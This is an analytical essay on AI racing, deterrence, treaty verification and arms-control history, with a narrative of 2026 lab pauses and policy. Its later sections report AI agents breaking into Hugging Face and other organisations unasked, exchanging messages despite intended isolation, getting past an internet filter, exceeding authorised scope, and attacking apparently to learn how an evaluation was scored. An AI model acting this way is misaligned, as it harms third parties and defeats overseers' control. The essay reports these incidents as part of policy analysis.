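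AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on countries monitoring each other's progress, and that this monitoring is harder than MAIM's inventors acknowledge. A model's developers often cannot predict what it will be able to do, and they can make it more capable after training by giving it better tools. Knowing what a model was built for is not enough either, because, as MIRI notes, one built to write better software will probably be better at AI research too.

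Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to notice and respond. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact red lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and no country has tested that threshold.

Wildeford and Delaney cite the same American threat as an argument against MAIM. China might not dare to disable an American data centre with a cyberattack, because doing so might risk a nuclear reply. A threat to sabotage a project is only as believable as the saboteur's willingness to face retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

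### Can sabotage stop a project?

Even a successful attack might only cause a delay. Developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to the last good one. They can also rebuild data centres or spread their work over several. MIRI estimates that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, sabotage slowed both sides' AI projects but never halted them.

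A delay may not be enough to deter anyone. Suppose a government values superintelligence at 100 and must spend 5 on a project to build it, whether or not the project works. If sabotage has a probability *q* of stopping the project for good, going ahead is worth 100(1 − *q*) − 5, while giving up is worth 0. Sabotage deters the government only if *q* is more than 95%. If sabotage works half the time, going ahead is still worth 45, and the saboteur would have to threaten at least that much extra damage, probably to targets outside the project. MIRI calls this a shift from deterrence by denial to deterrence by punishment, and considers it far more dangerous. Leaders who dislike risk might give up at a lower *q*. But anyone who thinks superintelligence brings world domination must value it very highly, which makes a delay less likely to deter them.

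Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) made a similar objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published within days of the strategy. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as saying that halting a project is about as bad for a country as having a rival destroy it, since the country loses the project either way. It might as well continue and hope the rival doesn't attack. They also warned of premature attacks based on poor intelligence, and the missile gap shows how poor intelligence can be.

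Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even against a determined rival. The threat of sabotage would push the rival towards slower, less alarming methods, or make it spend heavily on protection. If it chose protection and refused all talks, everyone would know what it intended. They add that most of the dangers their critics list come from the race and would exist without MAIM.

States don't need a doctrine to be tempted to sabotage a rival's superweapon, and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars. But if sabotage mostly buys time, MAIM can slow a race, and states still have to use that time to reach an agreement. In 2025, MIRI asked why nobody had yet seen states go beyond export controls if they had such strong reasons to interfere. Governments may not have believed superintelligence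 was close, in which case they were not being deterred from building it either.

Hendrycks and Khoja regard deterrence as a route to inspections, because governments will not accept inspectors without a strong reason. MIRI finds this circular, because a threat works only if the country making it can see when a rival crosses the line, which requires the inspections that the threat is supposed to secure. MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or the data centres that house them in large numbers. Spies and satellites can find those without anyone's permission. The drawback is that countries would also give up some harmless uses of AI.

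### What an agreement would limit

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes that governments prevent AI systems from combining high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence, while allowing systems with only one or two of these, which he calls "Tool AI". Because an inspector cannot measure autonomy from outside, Aguirre would limit computing power instead. Developers would have to account for all the computing they use, and governments would set hard caps on how much anyone could use to train or run a model. Security features in the chips could help enforce the caps. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so governments would have few suppliers to watch.

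A cap on training compute is hard to enforce because a developer could use fewer chips for longer. Suppose the limit is 10²⁷ operations per training run, nearly 50 times what GPT-4 took. On the assumptions Berg and Ho used for their national project, a run of that size would occupy about 140,000 H100 chips for 100 days and draw about 200 megawatts, which inspectors could hardly miss. But 14,000 chips could do the same work in 1,000 days on about 20 megawatts, in what might pass for an ordinary commercial data centre.

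Cheating gets easier as algorithms improve. Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year. After two years at that rate, the 14,000 chips could match the original result in about 111 days. To compensate, the cap would have to fall every year, or the agreement would have to restrict research on algorithms, which a few people can do at a whiteboard. A limit on computing power can therefore gain several years, but it is probably not a permanent solution.

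### What inspectors could check

Chips are the best place to start. Manufacturers know how many they have made, and a register could record who bought each one. An inspector can check a chip's location by having a computer send it a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key built into its hardware and sends back. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software that its customers could choose to install. A fast reply shows only that the key is nearby, so the key must also be hard to extract from the chip. A new register also would not find chips that smugglers moved years ago.

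Satellites can spot large data centres from their cooling equipment and power lines, and meters can measure their electricity use, but neither method shows what the chips are doing. To make that checkable, a developer could keep a record of each training run, including copies of the model saved at intervals. Inspectors would repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the run on a computer both sides trusted and check whether the results matched. Any chip time not accounted for in the records would be suspicious. Inspectors could also limit the connections between groups of chips, since chips training a large model must exchange data constantly.

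Inspectors can also gather evidence by interviewing staff, and a treaty can protect those who report violations. A hidden project would have to recruit researchers, and colleagues abroad would notice their absence, as Flyorov noticed in 1942 that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission.

Mauricio Baker and colleagues reviewed such methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They found six approaches, some based on chips or monitoring devices attached to them and others on personnel. The approaches were largely independent, so someone who evaded one might still be caught by another. But some of the technology did not yet exist, and researchers had not tested other parts against serious attempts to cheat. The same year, Hendrycks and Khoja called the state of verification "early yet promising". Governments could soon count chips and watch large sites, but they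 could not yet confirm what a rival's chips were computing without risking exposure of the rival's secrets.

### A treaty without inspectors

Governments have tried an arms agreement with almost no verification. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, which the United States had already given up in 1969. Countries could keep germs for peaceful or protective purposes, so whether a laboratory violated the convention depended on its owners' intentions. The convention provided for no inspections. A country that suspected another of breaking the rules could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

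The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and soon afterwards greatly expanded its biological weapons programme through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and some respected American scientists found the meat story plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989.

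Without inspections, the Soviet side also remained suspicious, and suspicion can turn a trust dilemma into a race. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, believed that the United States had a secret weapons programme too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he visited American laboratories and found none.

In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. US officials argued that inspections would not catch cheats and might expose commercial and defence secrets. AI companies could object to inspections on the same grounds.

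### A treaty with inspectors

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side declared where its missiles were, and the other sent inspectors to count them and watch their destruction. By the middle of 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them.

The inspectors had to tell banned missiles from permitted ones, a problem that resembles one in AI. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 and still made the permitted SS-25, whose first stage looked much the same from outside. So American inspectors lived next to the factory for 13 years. They checked every vehicle large enough to carry an SS-20 and X-rayed missile containers, while Soviet inspectors did a similar job at a plant in Utah.

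Those inspections ended in 2001. Russia later developed a cruise missile that, according to the United States, broke the treaty. The United States accused Russia publicly in 2014, Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. American intelligence had detected the violation, but that did not make Russia stop. An AI agreement would need some penalty for cheating. The threat of sabotage could be that penalty, and it might work better with inspections than alone, because inspectors would supply the evidence that MAIM lacks.

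### Germs or missiles?

Katzke and Futerman think AI is closer to missiles than to biological weapons. They argue that verification has worked when inspectors could tell the forbidden activity from civilian ones and when that activity was not integrated into the economy. A missile with a range of 2,000 kilometres has no civilian use. Biological weapons meet neither condition, because the same fermenter can produce vaccine or anthrax. In their view, a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would be a huge, separate undertaking that no hospital or bank depends on.

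That is true of the project they imagine, but not of how companies build AI now. American laboratories train each new model to sell it, and the same chips serve customers the next day. MIRI's point about general progress also counts against them, because an inspector who found a company training a better programming assistant could not easily tell whether it was also building an automated AI researcher. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* lists the difficulty of observing thresholds among the first limits of comparing AI with nuclear weapons.

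How well an agreement on AI can be verified depends largely on what it forbids. If it limits the number of chips in one place, inspectors have large objects to count, as they did at the Votkinsk missile plant, but if it forbids research "aimed at superintelligence", they have to judge intentions, as with biological weapons. An agreement should therefore limit hardware, even though hardware is only a rough guide to danger. But as algorithms improve and a dangerous project needs fewer chips, limits on AI will become harder to verify, as limits on biological weapons already are.

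Cheating could also matter more than it did in either case. The Soviet Union gained no decisive advantage from its anthrax, because the United States still had its nuclear weapons. If supporters of racing are right, a country that secretly built superintelligence might gain one. That risk is a reason for stricter checks and wide safety margins. Since a race would have no inspectors at all, the risk is a reason to reject any agreement only if racing would still leave the country safer.

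### Building it together

Another proposal is to give the dangerous work to a single international body. In 1946 Oppenheimer helped write an American plan for nuclear energy based on this idea. It argued that inspectors could never be sure whether a national uranium plant was working on power or bombs, and proposed that an international authority own the mines and run the plants. Anyone else who mined uranium or ran such a plant would be breaking the rules whatever their purpose, so inspectors would no longer have to judge it.

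The plan failed because the United States wanted to keep its bombs until the controls worked, while the Soviet Union wanted the United States to give them up first.

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a similar arrangement for AI, in which only a multinational consortium would be allowed to develop the most advanced systems. Its members would have little of what *Racing to the Precipice* calls enmity towards each other's success, because they would share it. They could also take as long as they needed to work on safety.

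A joint project has its own weaknesses. Every member would learn the methods, so a country that left could start a rival project only slightly behind. Whoever ran the joint project would hold even more power than the head of a national one, with no competitor left to expose misconduct. The country hosting the computers could also seize them and gain most of what the others had paid for. To prevent this, members would probably have to split the chips or the model weights between countries so that none could run the system alone.

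The American lead creates the same dispute over the order of steps as in 1946. The leading country gives up more by joining an agreement, and a country that is behind will suspect that the agreement is meant to keep it there. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum nevertheless expect cooperation to deliver most of what racing promises at much lower risk. They think carefully designed deterrence could also help dissuade a rival from racing. Their case for cooperation is stronger for modest steps, such as sharing safety research, than for a single world laboratory, because rivals can take modest steps before they trust each other. The United States and China could discuss such steps in the AI dialogue they announced in September 2026.

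### A crash programme for safety

A government can also give AI safety, rather than more powerful AI, the priority of a Manhattan Project. The economist Samuel Hammond called for a "Manhattan Project for AI safety" in 2023. In the RAND report *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to prepare for AGI however it arrives, by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter hostile uses of AI. They state explicitly that the strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down.

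Such a programme requires nobody's consent, and most of it gives a rival little reason for alarm. But it would not end a race, and in the model by Stafford and colleagues, governments are sometimes tempted to deploy the technology sooner when it is safer.

It would also have to pass Levin and Maas's test for any crash programme, which is whether money can buy the result. It is unclear whether alignment passes, because nobody has a list of sub-problems that would add up to a controllable superintelligence, and nobody has one for AGI either. Verification looks much more like the atomic bomb project in 1942, because the parts are known: chips that reveal tampering, devices that monitor the traffic between them, and trusted computers for repeating a sample of the work. Different teams can build these parts at the same time, and other teams can give quick feedback by trying to break them.

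Governments have done something like this before. In the late 1950s, talks on banning nuclear tests stalled partly because seismologists could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. From 1959 ARPA funded Vela Uniform, a large research programme on the problem, which helped to set up more than 100 standard seismic stations around the world. The research came too late for the 1963 treaty, which banned tests in the air, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections they would need. By the time governments signed a complete ban in 1996, the science of detection was far better, but the nuclear powers had conducted well over a thousand more underground tests.

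## The 2026 incidents, pauses and calls to slow down

Treaties and joint projects depend on governments, but in 2026 companies were the first to hold back. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work while competing hard with each other and with Google. Their pauses are the best evidence so far on whether competition stops companies from being cautious.

### A promise that depended on a lead

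In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop developing its models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Under the new version of the policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

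The argument for this condition is reasonable, since a company that stops alone may just let less careful developers take the lead. In *Racing to the Precipice*, too, a team's lead limits how careful it can be without losing the race. But if every company adopted Anthropic's rule and none was far ahead, none would pause, however dangerous its models became.

### The July breach

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. Nobody had asked them to attack it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its agents had probably carried it out.

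METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation on 26 August. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks the industry would be wrong to dismiss the breach just because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His warning assumes that agents become more capable while developers control them no better than OpenAI did in July.

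Anthropic had less serious failures of its own. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

None of this shows that competition caused the breaches. METR studied how the agents behaved, not whether OpenAI would have isolated them better without rivals. But two leading companies made the same kind of mistake within months of each other, so the problem is probably in how the industry tests agents rather than in one careless team.

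### A letter from the laboratories

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark signed it. Nearly a quarter of the signatories, 267 in all, were anonymous, according to a copy of that day's list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter soon had more than 1,200 signatures, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

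OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told reporters that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow AI development and that his company had helped shape the letter's wording. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories did not think any laboratory could realistically slow down alone.

The letter asked for less than its title suggests. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories wanted the means to slow development if that ever became necessary, so someone could sign it and go on building at full speed. Despite the Axios headline, the letter also doesn't show which game the companies are in, because players in either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma would welcome an agreement that bound everyone. The companies' behaviour without an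 agreement is better evidence, because players in a prisoner's dilemma don't hold back without one.

### What the companies stopped

Between August and November, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced two pauses. Most affected either pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, or reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards.

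| Announced | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, though its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |
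| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

The August pauses came soon after the breaches and did not stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-6 Astra. The company began the release on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest run.

OpenAI's September pause was broader. The Press Trust of India linked it to the agent that had got past an internet filter on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said the pause had hurt its competitive position.

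That loss was limited, since OpenAI still released a new flagship model in November, as did Anthropic. *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control"), on the Bulgarian site Actualno, notes that both companies said they meant to slow this work, not stop it.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. In 2024 he had wanted a coalition of democracies to scale up AI quickly and gain a clear advantage. He now wrote that companies had to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. His reasons were the July breach and the growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI. He thought this use of AI had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and that progress could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results.

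He also answers the argument that AI development should move fast because safety researchers need the newest systems to work on. He thinks this was right in 2023, when some researchers called for a pause, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively. He compares studying their risks to learning human psychology from bacteria. But he thinks present models are good enough to learn from, and that an extra year or two of work on them before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger.

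His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

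Anthropic committed only to the first step, which does not slow development. The step is useful because rivals have more reason to trust a company's promise to pause if someone outside the company can confirm it. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The steps that would slow development depend on what other companies and countries do. Amodei also expected coordinated pacing to preserve both commercial advantage and the American lead, which makes it easier for the US government to support than for the Chinese government.

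Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg, however, implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down, and said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Meta's delay shows that a company can hold back a product without a pact, but a company acting alone can also end its delay as soon as a competitor gets ahead.

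Alexandr Wang, who had placed the "AI War" advertisement before becoming Meta's chief AI officer, later sounded more worried than Zuckerberg. On 22 November he wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than they were, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

### Trump, the Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

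President Trump rejected the calls for restraint. In September he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported. At a summit in Shenzhen in November he opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology. He called AI "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and that people had to watch it.

His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A lead can help because a better model may find and repair a weakness before a worse one exploits it. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from a frontier American laboratory, and a lead over China does not protect against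 that.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor can tell the public whether a company follows its own rules, but the Accord gives nobody the power to stop a company whose rules are too weak.

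Days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Clayton's job is to develop "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", as quoted in Mint's column *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind*. The column welcomes this after a period in which Washington hardly oversaw the industry.

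The Justice Department set up a separate task force to work with Clayton's. Its founding memo lists six functions, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. They include organising criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommending enforcement priorities and advising on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation". The task force's main targets are foreign spies, criminal gangs and fraudsters. A developer whose own agents escape during a test does not fit easily into any of those groups.

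### Talks with China

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the talks. They agreed to set up a channel for reporting major AI incidents and to meet again before the end of the year, as Taiwan's United Daily News reports in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("The US-China AI dialogue takes the stage"). The White House promised that the next meeting would take place by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

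Bessent said the two sides would share methods for testing AI and set up a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The July breach shows why such a channel could matter. If an American company's agents had broken into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing might have taken it for an attack by the US government. A quick explanation could prevent retaliation even between countries that trust each other little. But neither measure would limit how fast either country develops AI.

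Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without a human. Neither government put this in a written statement, and Bessent said it had nothing to do with competition over AI. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. China threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough.

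The two governments had set their next AI dialogue for 27 November. Three days earlier, Gilad Abiri wrote in Caixin that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system, and he still treated the meeting as upcoming. By early December there was no public confirmation that it had taken place.

Chinese specialists responded to the American executives. At a forum in Hong Kong that week, Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said development came first and restrictions should apply only to systems able to exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs an institute on China's AI strategy, thought evidence and market conditions should set the pace of progress, not appeals from powerful people with interests at stake. He preferred civil aviation's model of safety standards and compulsory incident reports. DonanımHaber's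 *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* ("Chinese experts opposed OpenAI and Anthropic's call to slow AI") adds that the specialists supported working with the United States on safety.

These men advise the Chinese government but do not speak for it. Their position leaves more room for agreement than a refusal would. Shared standards and incident reports are close to Amodei's first step and to what the dialogue was supposed to discuss. An agreed limit on the pace of AI development is much further off, especially while American chip restrictions make any call to slow down look like an attempt to preserve the American lead.

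### The elections and Anthropic's November delay

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on 3 November. Novak's *DOJ Launches 'Super Intelligence' Task Force Because Apparently We're Still Doing This* gave an early count of at least 54 of 100 Senate seats and 252 of 435 House seats. This made safety legislation more likely, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. Some Democrats want much more than Amodei does. Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

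The new Congress cannot easily force any of this on Trump, who has two more years in office. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators. Even if Democrats won every race still undecided in that count, they would have 277 House seats and 56 Senate seats. The elections did more to change Trump's incentives than to change the law, because Democrats can hold hearings, investigate companies and attach AI rules to spending bills he needs.

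On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei addressed the new Congress in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed principles for federal legislation. He wanted Congress to require risk assessments and outside evaluators, and to let the government halt a model that had become too powerful to contain easily. He also asked it to bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using their newest models to train successors. He wanted to slow Chinese companies as well as American ones, so he backed three bills to tighten export controls on technology such as AI chips.

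In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, and said that no safety incident had caused the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei admitted that these would make up some of the lost time.

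Anthropic also adopted a voluntary 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use the model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could become longer. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, thought even 14 days could prevent a runaway loop in which each model immediately starts improving the next.

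The mathematician Olle Häggström disagreed in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), comparing the plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would take AI to a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days, or about 12 to 18 months, if each wait lasted the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to impose.

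The legal version would therefore provide roughly the extra year or two that Amodei said in September could make a large difference, and the voluntary version less than three months. Both figures are upper limits, because researchers could use the previous model in the meantime. Anthropic's own offer is useful as a trial of the idea, but far too short to achieve what Amodei says a slowdown is for.

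Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a shorter essay a few hours later. They proposed limits on how far a superintelligence's abilities may exceed people's, and said these limits could rise as safety techniques improved. They also wanted common standards, so that companies that spent longer on testing would not lose out to faster ones. A limit on capability could be harder to enforce than a waiting period, because there is no agreed scale for comparing a superintelligence's abilities with people's.

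### Did any of this create a national project?

The 2026 measures provide very little of the public money, priority access to supplies, central direction or secrecy that a new Manhattan Project would involve. Companies still pay for frontier AI, while the Genesis Mission funds scientific applications. The Accord does not give AI laboratories priority over other buyers of chips or turbines. Clayton's Force plans for threats and consults outsiders, but the companies still choose their own research.

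The government has moved furthest towards secrecy. It has put an intelligence chief in charge of AI policy, restricted China's access to chips and told prosecutors to protect American technology from misuse by foreign states. But it has not classified frontier research or moved researchers to a secure site. Giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees would make the laboratories more open.

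Aschenbrenner forecast that a frightening demonstration of AI would lead to a government takeover. The July breach was the first serious alarm, and it frightened many people inside the industry. Trump responded with a voluntary accord and a planning body, not a crash programme. Aschenbrenner could still be right, because a more destructive incident might bring a stronger reaction.

### Did competition prevent caution?

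The two companies' pauses show that competition does not make caution impossible. OpenAI gave up a planned release and accepted what it described as a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic's six-week delay is even harder to explain as the result of a race to the bottom. Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so by his account six weeks was a substantial part of any lead Anthropic had. Its February policy would hardly have required it to give up that much.

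Investors did not punish the company either, and its shares were up more than 10% on the day of the announcement. The rise is poor evidence that investors wanted a delay, because the shares were recovering from a fall the week before and there was speculation about Anthropic's research on encryption. It does suggest that the penalty for a short delay can be small.

The companies may also have paused out of ordinary self-interest. A company whose agents break into other businesses risks lawsuits, lost customers and new laws, and stopping to fix the problem may be the quickest way to keep selling. This explains the August and September pauses well but Anthropic's November delay less well, though a newly listed company that expects a Democratic Congress to regulate it has reasons to look responsible. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz makes a more basic objection to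 Anthropic's strategy of leading by example, arguing that the company has to stay near the front to have influence, which encourages others to race as well.

Competition seems to have limited how long and how much the companies paused. They stopped particular stages of work for weeks but kept selling models and running smaller experiments. Three of the four pauses came after something had gone wrong. For a longer slowdown, Amodei and Altman both asked for rules that would also bind their rivals, but none existed by early December.

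The companies also had fairly little to lose by stopping when they did, because no company appeared about to build AGI. Aschenbrenner's plan and those of many of his opponents depend on a developer stopping when it believes a few weeks could decide the outcome. Anthropic has said it will extend its delay beyond January if its safety work is not good enough. Doing so after a rival had released a clearly stronger model would be better evidence of restraint under pressure than anything either company did in 2026.
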